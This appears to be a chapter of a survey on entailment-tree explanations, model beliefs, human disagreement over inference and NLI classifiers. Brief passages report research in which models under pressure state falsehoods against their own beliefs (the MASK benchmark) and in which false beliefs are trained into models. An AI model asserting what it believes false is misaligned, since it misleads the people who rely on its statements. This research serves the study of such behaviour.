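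Tafjord and colleagues tested Entailer on two sets of multiple-choice questions that it had not trained on. It answered 75.2% correctly on OpenBookQA, which is about elementary science, and 75.4% on QuaRTz, which is about how one quantity affects another. When the same model scored the answers directly, it got 75.2% and 74.1%. The trees therefore had little effect on accuracy, but they took about six minutes per question.

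Six people from the researchers' institute also rated Entailer's one-step proofs of the correct answers to 100 questions, alongside explanations from an earlier system, Macaw. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's proofs and 34% of Macaw's explanations. They preferred Entailer's version 57% of the time and Macaw's 23%. The raters considered about 90% of Entailer's premises correct and only one incorrect, and found the rest too vague to judge, such as "claws are used for cracking open shells".

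That rating covers only correct answers, where false premises are presumably rarest. Tafjord and colleagues also looked at 51 questions that Entailer got wrong although the direct scores gave the right answer. A third of these errors came from a false belief. For example, one argument concluded that desert plants grow closer together from the false premise that plants have to do so to conserve water. Nearly half came from bad reasoning, most often an argument that restated its hypothesis as a premise. A model that assigns high confidence to a false statement will usually do the same for a paraphrase of it, so this kind of argument can easily pass the self-check.

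### Removing contradictions

Entailer scores each statement separately, so it can affirm two statements that contradict each other. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, give the example of a model that affirms that giraffes give live birth, affirms that spiders do too, and is surer about the spiders. Their system, REFLEX, puts a layer on top of Entailer's model to find and repair such conflicts:

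1. Turn each answer option into a hypothesis and chain backward from it, as Entailer does.
2. Add the negation of every statement, with a rule that exactly one of the pair should be true.
3. Add a rule that at least one of the answer options is true, and a weaker rule that no more than one is.
4. Ask the model whether each statement is true and whether each step follows, and record its confidence.
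5. Have a solver find the cheapest way to make everything consistent.

Reversing the model's verdict on statement $s$ costs $c_s$, its confidence in that verdict. Breaking rule $r$ costs $c_r$. The solver minimises

$$\sum_{s\ \text{reversed}} c_s \; + \sum_{r\ \text{broken}} c_r.$$

One of Kassner and colleagues' questions is about what happens when you heat ice. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the model labels three statements true: heating ice makes it melt (0.9), melting produces a puddle (0.8), and these two together imply that heating ice leaves a puddle (0.9). But when asked about that conclusion directly, the model labels it false (0.3). Reversing that last label carries a penalty of 0.3, and every other repair carries at least 0.8, so the solver reverses it, which gives the right answer. Real graphs are much larger, with over 350 nodes per question on average.

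Kassner and colleagues measured consistency by taking every rule whose premises the system accepted and counting how often it accepted the conclusion as well.

| Questions | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

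Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points, but some gain was expected because the solver is designed to reduce the number of broken rules. Accuracy is more informative, and it hardly changed. Beliefs can be consistent and still be false, and in one case the solver introduced an error by making them consistent. The model correctly denied that river deltas could always provide fresh water, but it was confident that deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs could always provide fresh water, so the solver reversed the denial.

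In a sample of 50 wrong answers, about 30% involved a false belief that the solver failed to fix, and about another 30% lacked a necessary rule. For one question, the graph did not include the fact that people have two lungs, so REFLEX answered that a human cannot survive losing one.

REFLEX also does not change the underlying model. The model would give the same answer as before if asked again about spiders, so the consistent set of beliefs exists only in the graph.

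### Is answering "yes" the same as believing?

Tafjord and colleagues count a model as believing X if it answers "yes" to the question "Is X true?", and Kassner and colleagues use the same definition. Both teams acknowledge that a stricter definition could also require a "yes" to paraphrases and implications of X. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) defends question-answering as a measure of belief but concedes that it gives only a "narrow window".

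Some philosophers object that a model's answers are the wrong place to look for its beliefs. According to *Are language models rational?* (2024), a model may have internal states that represent the world without any of them being beliefs. It is unclear whether these states are more like beliefs or like suppositions, which, unlike beliefs, are not defective when false. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four standards for an internal state to count as a belief, none of which a single "yes" establishes: accuracy, coherence with other beliefs, uniformity across subjects, and use in what the model does.

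It also doesn't help that models write as if they mean what they say. People who assert something normally vouch for believing it, which is why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that most of 12 models recognise the absurdity, but the models seemed to recall it as a famous puzzle rather than work it out from what a speaker would have to believe.

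A more practical approach is to test whether a model's answer to one question predicts its other behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases for each of three questions, including whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. They used 16 prompts for each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet, and tried to explain all 16 responses with a single number, the model's degree of belief. For the strongest models, a belief inferred from some of the responses correctly predicted how the other responses would rank a pair of cases about 80–95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable.

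Smolin and Wilder warn against treating any single answer as a model's belief, but they found that a strong model's stated probability measures its belief fairly well. Entailer and REFLEX, which introduced the "yes" test, use a model from the early 2020s, so the test was probably least reliable in those systems.

Other recent results point to gaps between what models state and what they do. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the patient. The decision helped predict the true diagnosis even after accounting for the stated probability, so that probability left out some of the information the model had. The discrepancy was small for the strongest models. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models in strategic games earned less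 than they could have by acting on their own stated beliefs. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) examines models that answer a question correctly but fail when it is reworded.

### Saying yes without meaning it

In all these cases the model may be inconsistent, or it may assert something it would deny in other circumstances. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, put models in situations that rewarded a false statement about some fact, then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms. They credited a model with a belief only if its neutral answers agreed. Under pressure, ten well-known models contradicted these beliefs in 27% to 63% of cases. Larger models were more accurate about the facts but no more honest.

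Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are outdated, but the method suggests how to have a model check the premises of its own tree. The question of whether a premise is true should come in a fresh conversation, in neutral terms and more than once. Asking it in the same conversation, just after the model has argued from that premise, partly tests whether the model will stick to its argument.

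Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, also tried to plant false beliefs in models, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. When they put the claim in the prompt, the model used it in tasks like writing software for a smart oven, but often abandoned it when someone argued back. When they trained the model on thousands of invented documents that took the claim for granted, it usually kept the belief when challenged. But even a trained belief could depend on the question. One model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. The same model can therefore give opposite answers to "Is X true?" and "What is wrong with this passage?", and it isn't obvious which answer reflects what the model believes.

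Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small model to treat any statement in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. On simple questions about claims it had never trained on, it did so 86% of the time, up from 9% before training. They then rewarded it for never mentioning where the claim came from. This made its behaviour look even more like belief, but they point out that training a model against a test makes the test harder to trust. So they also examined the model's internal activity for signs that it represented the claims as false, and found few.

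The same problem would arise if a developer trained a model to write trees whose premises it affirms. The model could learn to write premises it believes, or it could learn to affirm whatever it had written. The trees and self-check scores might look identical in both cases.

### Looking premises up

The alternative is to take premises from a trusted source, or to require that a source support them. EntailmentWriter took its premises from a collection of about 11,000 science facts, but it ran only one search, using the hypothesis as the query. That works badly for facts far down the tree. For example, a tree explaining why an astronaut needs the oxygen in a spacesuit backpack must include the fact that a human is a kind of animal, which shares almost no words with the hypothesis.

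Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner*, addressed this by alternating between searching and writing. Their system, IRGR, works as follows:

1. Retrieve up to 25 facts. The first 15 are those closest to the hypothesis. The search for the rest also takes into account the facts already found, since facts deep in a tree often resemble each other more than they resemble the root.
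2. Write one step from these facts.
3. Search again, using the hypothesis and the latest step as the query.
4. Repeat until a step concludes with the hypothesis.

IRGR produced fully correct trees for 11.5% of EntailmentBank questions, compared with 2.9% for a version of EntailmentWriter with more than ten times as many parameters. Its score fell to 8.2% without the repeated searches and to 3.2% with one plain search. Retrieval was still the weak point, as the improved first search found every premise in the annotators' tree for only about 45% of questions. Repeated searches raised this to 51%, but only when Ribeiro and colleagues supplied the annotators' intermediate conclusions as queries. The premises that the first search missed were on average deeper in the tree and shared fewer words with the hypothesis.

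IRGR starts from a hypothesis known to be true. In Weir, Clark and Van Durme (2022), in *NELLIE*, the system has to choose between answers, and it accepts an answer only if it can trace every leaf to its collection of facts or to the question itself. To prove a hypothesis, NELLIE does the following:

1. Look for a fact that entails the hypothesis, and stop if there is one.
2. Otherwise, write many pairs of premises that might entail it. For some pairs, take one premise straight from the collection and write only the other.
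3. Discard a pair if a classifier rejects the step, or if a model asked about the premises judges either of them false.
4. Repeat the procedure for each remaining premise that does not come from the collection.

NELLIE therefore applies both tests, but it uses a model's judgment only as a filter, and a fact must still support every leaf. This requirement makes the search much harder. Entailer considers at most a couple of dozen decompositions, while NELLIE may have to consider hundreds or thousands to find one that its facts support.

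Despite this restriction, NELLIE answered 71.4% of EntailmentBank questions correctly. With a model of the same size, Entailer scored 48.7%, or 64.9% when limited to one step. With its full-size model, it scored 73.2%. Weir and colleagues inspected 50 of NELLIE's trees for correct answers and found 39 fully acceptable. Most of the other 11 had an incomplete step.

### Searching Wikipedia

NELLIE needs a tidy collection of one-sentence facts, which few subjects have. TREEWISE, the later system that Weir and colleagues built on it, can use Wikipedia. For each hypothesis, it retrieves passages and checks whether any of them entails it. If none does, a language model writes inferences from the passages, then proposes decompositions of the hypothesis that could use them. A filter removes decompositions whose premises would not be enough to prove the hypothesis, and the search continues with the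 premises of the rest. Weir and colleagues trained the filter on judgments that GPT-4 made using the scoring rules from their RDTE dataset.

Weir and colleagues compared TREEWISE with two simpler generators. One retrieves facts once and writes the whole tree, and the other alternates between retrieving facts and writing a step. Each wrote five trees for every answer option, and a trained model picked the best. Besides accuracy, they reported a *tree integrity* score. GPT-4 grades every step in a tree, and the tree's score is the lowest of those grades. The table lists accuracy, then tree integrity, both out of 100.

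| System | EntailmentBank, using science facts | EntailmentBank, using Wikipedia | HotpotQA, using Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREEWISE | 79.2 / 75.2 | 73.2 / 74.7 | 51.3 / 66.6 |
| One step at a time | 66.4 / 69.5 | 56.8 / 68.3 | 47.5 / 58.8 |
| Whole tree at once | 68.7 / 66.4 | 57.6 / 66.4 | 48.5 / 59.1 |

TREEWISE's lead is largest on science questions with Wikipedia as the source. Its accuracy fell 6 points when the source changed from the science facts to Wikipedia, while the accuracy of the simpler generators fell about 10. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts about things like films and their directors, TREEWISE leads by under 3 points of accuracy, or about 12 questions, which could be chance.

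The integrity scores call for some caution because GPT-4 graded the trees and the filter was trained on GPT-4's judgments, so TREEWISE may have learned to produce trees that GPT-4 rates highly. That can't fully explain the scores, because TREEWISE with a filter not trained on those judgments still scored 71.6 on science questions with science facts, above both simpler generators. The scores measure the quality of the inferences, so a tree could score well even if the system had misread the passages at the bottom.

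### How retrieval goes wrong

Often the right fact is missing or the search doesn't find it. Weir and colleagues examined 136 questions that NELLIE got wrong, and the most common cause by far was that it found no proof of the correct answer. Sometimes nobody had written the fact down. OpenBookQA questions, for example, need everyday knowledge such as the fact that a suit of armour is made of metal. When they added a set of such statements to NELLIE's collection, its accuracy on these questions rose by 11 to 12 points. A leaf without a source may therefore be true, and perhaps too obvious for anyone to have written down.

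A system can also find a true statement that only seems to support the premise. NELLIE "proved" that planting a tree harms an ecosystem, because planting trees is a human activity and human activity can have a negative effect on an ecosystem. It also "proved" that cutting wood with a saw requires light, using the fact that *seeing* requires light, apparently because it treated "saw" as the past tense of "see". To catch such errors, a reader has to compare each leaf with its source, not just check that it has one. This comparison is itself a judgement about entailment, with the usual difficulties.

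Finally, the source may be wrong. NELLIE treats everything in its collection as true by definition, and neither IRGR nor TREEWISE rates its sources. This is reasonable for science facts that people wrote for the purpose, but it is riskier for Wikipedia and would be reckless for the open web. Weir and colleagues present it as an advantage that anyone can improve NELLIE by adding statements to its collection, but NELLIE would also treat any false statement added this way as true.

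### Checking claims one at a time

Fact-checking systems often split a text into separate claims, search for evidence on each, and use a model to classify whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. An entailment tree makes the first stage easy because its leaves are already a list of claims. It also makes the search easier because a checker with a finished tree can search for each leaf directly, whereas IRGR had to predict which facts might be useful before generating the steps that would use them.

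In Chu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed closely with people, which suggests that the final judgement can be very reliable when good evidence is available. Smaller checkers cost less to run but can make errors on reworded claims.

Claims can also lose their meaning when a checker takes them out of context. In one of REFLEX's questions, the expected answer was that mountain glaciers could always provide fresh water. The model took "always" literally, judged it true that glaciers will not always be there, and rejected the answer. Kassner and colleagues suggest attaching the question to each statement to make the intended meaning clear. But the question could also reveal which verdict would be convenient.

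The wording of a search also affects which sources it finds. P3 in the airport tree states that traffic congestion usually decreases as an area gains pathways. A search for that sentence will tend to find sources that agree with it. The strongest evidence against it is in research on "induced demand", the extra traffic that new roads attract, and much of that research uses different words. REFLEX negates every statement to look for contradictions among the model's beliefs, and a fact-checker could likewise use negated statements to look for opposing sources.

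The word "usually" makes P3 hard to settle, even with evidence from both sides. A passage about one city where a new road relieved congestion doesn't establish P3, and one about a city where a new road filled up doesn't refute it. The checker would need a survey of many cases, and would then have to decide whether findings about roads apply to runways.

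## Do people agree on whether a step follows?

Five people first judged, for a standard NLI dataset, whether it follows that a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones is listening to music, and three thought it did. But when Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) put the same question to 100 people in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, 93 chose neutral.

Steps in an entailment tree raise the same kind of question, usually with two or three premises instead of one. A verifier's verdict isn't worth much if the next careful verifier would probably give a different one. People split on these questions for at least four reasons:

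- *Ambiguous wording.* Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, asked nine people whether "John and Anna are married" contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple". Four thought it did. The other five chose neutral, presumably because John and Anna might be married to other people.
- *Different background assumptions.* A person is gliding with a huge parachute as the sun rises. Nie and colleagues' 100 readers split evenly on whether it follows that the person is "falling to safety". Readers who picture a skydiver will probably accept this, while readers who picture a paraglider may not.
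- *Different thresholds.* Two readers can agree that the woman with headphones is probably listening to music and still disagree about whether "probably" is enough.
- *Error.* A text mentions that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, describe an annotator who decided this entailed that preprints can cost as much as $5, then rejected that label on seeing it again.

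How to resolve a disagreement about whether a step follows depends on its cause, but a split vote looks the same whatever the cause. Clearer wording can settle an ambiguity, an extra premise can state a background assumption, and a second check can catch an error. If people differ on how much support a conclusion needs, they have to agree on a standard.

### More votes and more context

If careless mistakes caused all the disagreement, it would average out with enough raters. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* by asking 50 people to rate each of about 500 pairs on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed unreliable raters, each pair had 39 ratings on average.

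They reasoned that if everyone has the same answer in mind but sometimes errs, the ratings should form a single peak. So for each pair they held back ten ratings, fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of curves to the rest, and checked which predicted the held-back ratings better. Most pairs had one peak, but 20% had a substantial second one. The extra peaks generally improved the predictions, so they weren't just noise. For one of the split pairs, the answer depended on whether "swatting" something is necessarily forceful.

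Nie and colleagues' dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 labels for each of 3,113 such pairs. They chose pairs on which the majority label had received only three of the original five votes. They also screened their workers strictly, and about 40% of applicants failed an opening test of five easy pairs. With 100 votes, the majority label changed for 25% of the pairs from one source dataset and 32% of those from the other. Because the chosen pairs were unusually contested, these changes affect only about 4–5% of the full source datasets.

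When Nie and colleagues had another 100 people label a sample of the pairs, the new majority matched the old one 94% of the time for one source and 86% for the other. A large group therefore gives fairly repeatable results, even on contested pairs, but a panel of five may not. On the parachute example, any panel's verdict is a matter of chance.

Giving people more information doesn't reliably make them agree more either. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters two words, two sentences, or a paragraph and a sentence. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which might explain part of the increase.

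Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, gave judges more information by showing them a photograph rather than more text. Five people judged each of 225 hypotheses against the photograph's caption, then against the photograph itself. Disagreement fell for 63 hypotheses and rose for 85, with no clear change overall. Judges who felt confident may also not have realized that others disagreed. When their judgments from the captions split three to two, they rated their confidence at 4.7 out of 6 on average, compared with 5.4 when they were unanimous.

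Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, found that logical words such as "not", "every", "most" and "only", together with related features, accounted for only about 3–5% of the variation in how much people disagreed on the ChaosNLI pairs. Training judges in formal logic would probably leave most of the disagreement on pairs like these in place.

### Asking for a probability

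One way to avoid arguing over thresholds is to ask how likely the hypothesis is. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, collected probabilities for 61,597 pairs, using a slider with extra-fine steps near 0% and 100%. All five hypotheses below had the label "neutral" for the text "A man is singing into a microphone":

| Hypothesis | Average probability |
| --- | --- |
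| A man performs a song. | 95% |
| A man is performing on stage. | 84% |
| A male performer is singing a special and meaningful song. | 15% |
| A man performing in a bar. | 14% |
| A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. | 0.6% |

These are very different degrees of support, and a three-way label hides the difference. If judges give probabilities, a supervisor can choose a cut-off afterwards instead of leaving each judge to choose one privately. People still give different estimates. When Chen and colleagues collected a second round of probabilities for some of the pairs, the new averages correlated at only 0.70 with the originals.

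An average can also hide ambiguity. Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, note that readers may choose neutral because they see no strong reason either way, or because they see strong reasons both ways. The paper's example is two people embracing, who face opposite ways in an ordinary hug but the same way if one hugs the other from behind. An average of 50% could mean that everyone is unsure, or that half the readers are certain of each interpretation. More evidence might help readers who are unsure, but a split between interpretations calls for clearer wording.

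### Separating ambiguity, error and strictness

Liu and colleagues tested how much clearer wording helps. Their dataset, AmbiEnt, has 1,645 pairs. About a third are ambiguous, and these come with a rewording for each interpretation. On a sample of the ambiguous pairs, chance-corrected agreement among nine people was 0.12, barely better than guessing, and it rose to 0.67 on the reworded versions. For example, all nine agreed that "John and Anna are married to each other" contradicts the claim that they are not a couple.

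Liu and colleagues picked these pairs for their ambiguity, so the result doesn't show how much disagreement in general comes from ambiguity. It does suggest that rewording is worth trying first. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) proposes routinely writing out each interpretation before judging whether the hypothesis follows. In the airport tree, P3 could specify "road traffic". More readers might then accept it as true, but they would also see that the step to I2 needs a premise connecting roads with runways.

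Weber-Genzel and colleagues looked for labelling errors instead. Four annotators labelled 500 ChaosNLI pairs and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without names attached. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own reason for it. By this test, 38% of the pairs had at least one wrong label.

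After annotators withdrew those of their own labels that they judged wrong, chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only labels that most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69, although that is partly circular, since it discards minority views. Error therefore explains some of the disagreement, but even after these withdrawals, each pair still had 1.5 acceptable labels on average.

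Some of the remaining disagreement comes from a stable difference in how strict the judges are. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these judgements and found that whether a label was accepted depended about as much on the judge as on the pair. Their estimates imply that on a typical pair, an average judge accepts about 90% of labels, a fairly strict judge 76% and a fairly lenient one 97%. These figures are rough because there were only four judges. If strictness is a lasting trait, asking the same judges to look again won't remove the difference.

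### Thirty rules for a good step

Steps in a tree have further complications, because a premise may be irrelevant or may repeat another premise. Weir and colleagues wrote detailed rules for judging such steps and used them to build a dataset called RDTE, short for Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment. GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote about 1,000 decompositions for school science questions and HotpotQA questions. Two of the paper's authors then rated each one from 1 to 5 on:

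- *Relevance*: whether each premise helps to support the hypothesis.
- *Factuality*: whether each premise is true. They skipped this for HotpotQA, since few people know when an obscure actor was born.
- *Redundancy*: whether each premise adds anything to the others, with 5 meaning that it is entirely new.
- *Sufficiency*: whether the premises together are enough to establish the hypothesis.

A decomposition passes if it scores 4 or 5 for sufficiency. More than 30 conditions guide the scores. These are some of the ones for science questions:

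| Condition | Highest sufficiency score |
| --- | --- |
| The premises contradict the conclusion. | 1 |
| The argument contains a logical error. | 2 |
| A premise scores 2 or lower for factuality or relevance. | 3 |
| The argument leaves out something that a ten-year-old would not work out from the question. | 3 |
| The argument leaves out something that a ten-year-old would work out. | 4 |

Here is one decomposition that failed:

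```
Erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide.
|
+-- Changes in the Grand Canyon's landscape include becoming wider.
+-- Erosion is one of the processes that can change a landscape.
+-- The Grand Canyon is a landscape.
```

All three premises got 5 for factuality, but the whole argument got only 2 for sufficiency. Nothing in it connects erosion with *widening*, and the last premise adds little.

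Under these rules, the airport tree's step to I1 would fail because it includes P2, which isn't needed. P2 would get at most 2 for relevance, which limits the step's sufficiency score to 3. Strangely, the rules would excuse the tree's largest gap, the leap from "usually decreases" to "most effective", because annotators must ignore the word "best" when a question asks for the best option and the argument leaves out the others.

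### How well did the raters agree?

Weir and colleagues' raters agreed 79% of the time before discussing their differences. But two people who each passed 27% of decompositions at random would agree 61% of the time. *Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. For example, if two raters disagree on 21% of items when chance would make them disagree on 45%, alpha is $1 - 0.21/0.45$, or about 0.53.

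| Judgements | Raw agreement | Alpha |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RDTE | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Entailer's decompositions | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3's decompositions | 0.61 | 0.31 |

Annotators for the two earlier sets were told little more than to say whether the reasoning went wrong. The RDTE rules probably helped, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the RDTE raters were also the researchers, developed the rules by rating examples together, and judged different decompositions. Even so, they disagreed about one item in five.

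After the annotators settled their disagreements by discussion, only 27% of the decompositions passed. Nearly half had an irrelevant premise, and 36% had a redundant one. No decomposition of a wrong science answer passed, which is reassuring because a good argument for a false conclusion must have a false premise.

Weir and colleagues then tested whether models could reproduce these verdicts. They scored each model by its *precision* $P$, the share of the decompositions it accepted that deserved to pass, and its *recall* $R$, the share of the deserving ones that it accepted. The $F_{0.5}$ score combines the two and gives more weight to precision, since accepting a bad step can ruin a whole tree:

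$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R}.$$

Accepting everything would score about 32 out of 100 if 27% deserved to pass.

| Classifier | Science | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small model trained on GPT-4's ratings | 66 | 56 |
| GPT-4 with the RDTE rules and examples | 59 | 53 |
| Entailer's own model | 48 | 38 |
| Off-the-shelf NLI model | 45 | 44 |
| ChatGPT with the RDTE rules and examples | 36 | 35 |

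No classifier scored as high as 70. On science questions, GPT-4 accepted 90% of the good decompositions, but 45% of all the decompositions it accepted were bad. All these models date from 2023 or earlier.

### A shared standard or an imposed one?

The higher agreement on RDTE could mean that people already share a standard for good arguments and the rules help them apply it. It could also mean only that the raters followed the same rules, whether or not those rules are good.

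Some evidence suggests that people share a standard for whether a step follows. Weir and colleagues attributed the vast majority of their disagreements to human error, such as overlooking a condition or a flaw in the reasoning. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators withdrew many labels after reading everyone's reasons. Brief instructions may also have made people look more divided than they are. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) notes that expert annotators in linguistics have often had dozens of pages of guidelines, while crowdworkers get a few phrases.

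But a rater who overlooked a condition made an error only according to the rules, and some of those rules are clearly choices. Another team could reasonably accept a valid step that includes an unnecessary premise, or decide that the word "best" matters. Weir and colleagues expect that people will have to reconsider what counts as sufficient for each new subject.

GPT-4's results also suggest that the RDTE rules impose a standard. Weir and colleagues tested it on RDTE's science questions and on BaRDa, a collection of items from the two earlier sets of judgements on which the annotators agreed. On RDTE's questions, GPT-4 scored 59 with the RDTE rules and examples and 44 with BaRDa's shorter instructions and examples. On BaRDa, it scored 76 with the RDTE rules and 83 with the shorter instructions. Each set of instructions worked better on the data whose standard it matched, whereas rules that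 simply made GPT-4 a better judge of arguments should have helped on both.

The rules probably do some of each. A checklist helps people notice a missing link or a repeated premise, which most readers would accept as flaws once they saw them. The rules also impose a separate decision about how serious a flaw must be before the step fails.

This matters when a supervisor asks a judge for a yes or no. Where people share a standard, a wrong answer is an oversight, so a checklist, a second look or more judges should help. But where their standards differ, two judges can give opposite answers without either making a mistake, and adding judges shows only how common each standard is.

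A supervisor could instead ask the judge what the step is missing and how likely the conclusion is given the premises, then apply a cut-off chosen in advance. An exam marker and an airport planner might agree on every gap in the runway argument, but the marker could still pass it while the planner sent it back.

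## Can an automatic classifier check the steps?

A search can propose hundreds of steps for one tree, far too many for people to read. Many systems use an NLI classifier, a model trained to label whether one text follows from another, which can score a step in a fraction of a second. Early classifiers often relied on clues that had little to do with whether the conclusion followed. Large language models are much more accurate, but things other than the argument can still affect their judgments.

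The training data is a large set of sentence pairs that people have labelled. For the best-known set, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), crowdworkers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. The classifier takes a caption and a sentence together and outputs three numbers, $z_E$, $z_N$ and $z_C$, for entailment, neutral and contradiction. Training raises the number for the correct label relative to the other two.

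To check a step, a program joins the premises into one text and supplies the conclusion as the hypothesis. The second step of the airport tree would look like this:

```
Text:        An airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes.
             As an area gains pathways, traffic congestion there
             usually decreases.

Hypothesis:  As an airport gains runways, traffic congestion in
             that area usually decreases.
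```

The program then turns the three numbers into a probability of entailment,

$$P(\text{entailment}) = \frac{e^{z_E}}{e^{z_E} + e^{z_N} + e^{z_C}},$$

and accepts the step if this is above a threshold. If the numbers were 2, 1 and −1, for instance, the probability would be about 0.71, so the step would pass at a threshold of 0.5 and fail at 0.9. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Decompose-and-Formalise*, use 0.9 for a similar job, checking that the short statements a model extracts from a long sentence really follow from it. A higher threshold lets through fewer bad steps but also rejects more good ones.

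A step usually has several premises that support its conclusion only in combination, while the text in an SNLI training pair is a single caption. A bad step can also look almost exactly like a good one, whereas the neutral sentences in SNLI mostly add a detail to a scene. This is why Yang and colleagues trained the NLProofS verifier on deliberately damaged steps.

### Guessing without the premises

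In 2018, two teams trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone, without the texts they were paired with. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Suchin Gururangan, Swabha Swayamdipta and colleagues found that a simple classifier chose the right label for about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts. Always guessing the most common label would have been right about a third of the time. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Adam Poliak and colleagues tried the same thing on ten datasets and did better than guessing the most common label on several of them.

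The clues came from the crowdworkers' habits. To write a false sentence, they often used a negative word such as "nobody". To write a true one, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "animal" for "dog". For sentences that might be true, they added details and superlatives like "most" or "favorite". These results mean that a classifier which sees both texts can get a respectable score by ignoring one of them, though they don't prove that it will.

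Suppose a classifier that relied on these clues checked the airport tree. I1, "an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes", has the general wording typical of entailment, so the classifier might accept it even if the only premise were P2, which doesn't mention pathways. H contains "most effective", a clue for neutral, so the classifier would probably reject the step from I2 to H. That would be correct, but the classifier would still reject H after someone added the missing premise that none of the other three measures would reduce congestion as much.

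### Matching words

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen found a different shortcut, which does use the premise. They suspected that classifiers accept a hypothesis when all its words appear in the premise. In their test set, HANS, every pair has this overlap, but the hypothesis follows only half the time. For example, "the doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "the doctor paid the actor", and "if the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "the artist slept".

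After training on MultiNLI, BERT, a leading language model of the time, labelled 84% of ordinary test pairs correctly. On HANS, it was nearly always right when the hypothesis followed from the premise, but when the hypothesis did not follow, its accuracy was far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Two bad conclusions from P3 of the airport tree, "as an area gains pathways, traffic congestion there usually decreases", would exploit this shortcut:

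| Conclusion | What is wrong |
| --- | --- |
| As traffic congestion there decreases, an area usually gains pathways. | It reverses cause and effect. |
| Traffic congestion there usually decreases. | It drops the condition that the area gains pathways. |

Every word of both conclusions is in P3. A classifier that matches words would accept both, and might reject a good step that used new wording.

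McCoy and colleagues largely fixed the problem by adding similar examples to BERT's training data, but this works only for shortcuts that someone has already found. For *Adversarial NLI* (2020), Yixin Nie, Adina Williams and colleagues looked for new weaknesses by having people write hypotheses that a current model would mislabel. They ran three rounds, each against a stronger model than the last. Even after training on examples from all three rounds, a large RoBERTa model scored 74% on the first round's test questions, 49% on the second's and 44% on the third's. Guessing would score about 33%. Training on adversarial data improved classifiers, but people who tried to find their mistakes still could.

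### Steps that models actually wrote

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduces REVEAL, a dataset for testing how well classifiers judge real reasoning. Three language models answered 704 questions about subjects such as sport and general knowledge, reasoning step by step. Annotators labelled the 3,360 steps in these answers. If a step introduced a fact, they compared it with passages from Wikipedia. If it drew an inference, they judged whether it followed from the question and earlier steps, assuming any facts in those steps were true.

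In one of their examples, the premises are that Texas has 39.53 million people and California has 39.24 million, and the conclusion is that Texas has the larger population. The conclusion follows from the premises, although the figure for Texas is wrong.

The annotators found these judgements hard too, with a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.46 on logical steps. Jacovi and colleagues excluded the 18% of answers that contained a step without a majority verdict and tested automatic judges on the rest.

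Each judge's overall score is the average of its score on good steps and its score on bad steps. About 80% of the logical steps were correct, so a judge that approved every step would be right about 80% of the time but score only about 44 out of 100.

| Judge | Does a passage support the claim? | Does the step follow? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NLI classifier (T5, 11 billion parameters) | 88.4 | 47.3 |
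| PaLM 2 | 85.9 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM | 85.1 | 68.6 |
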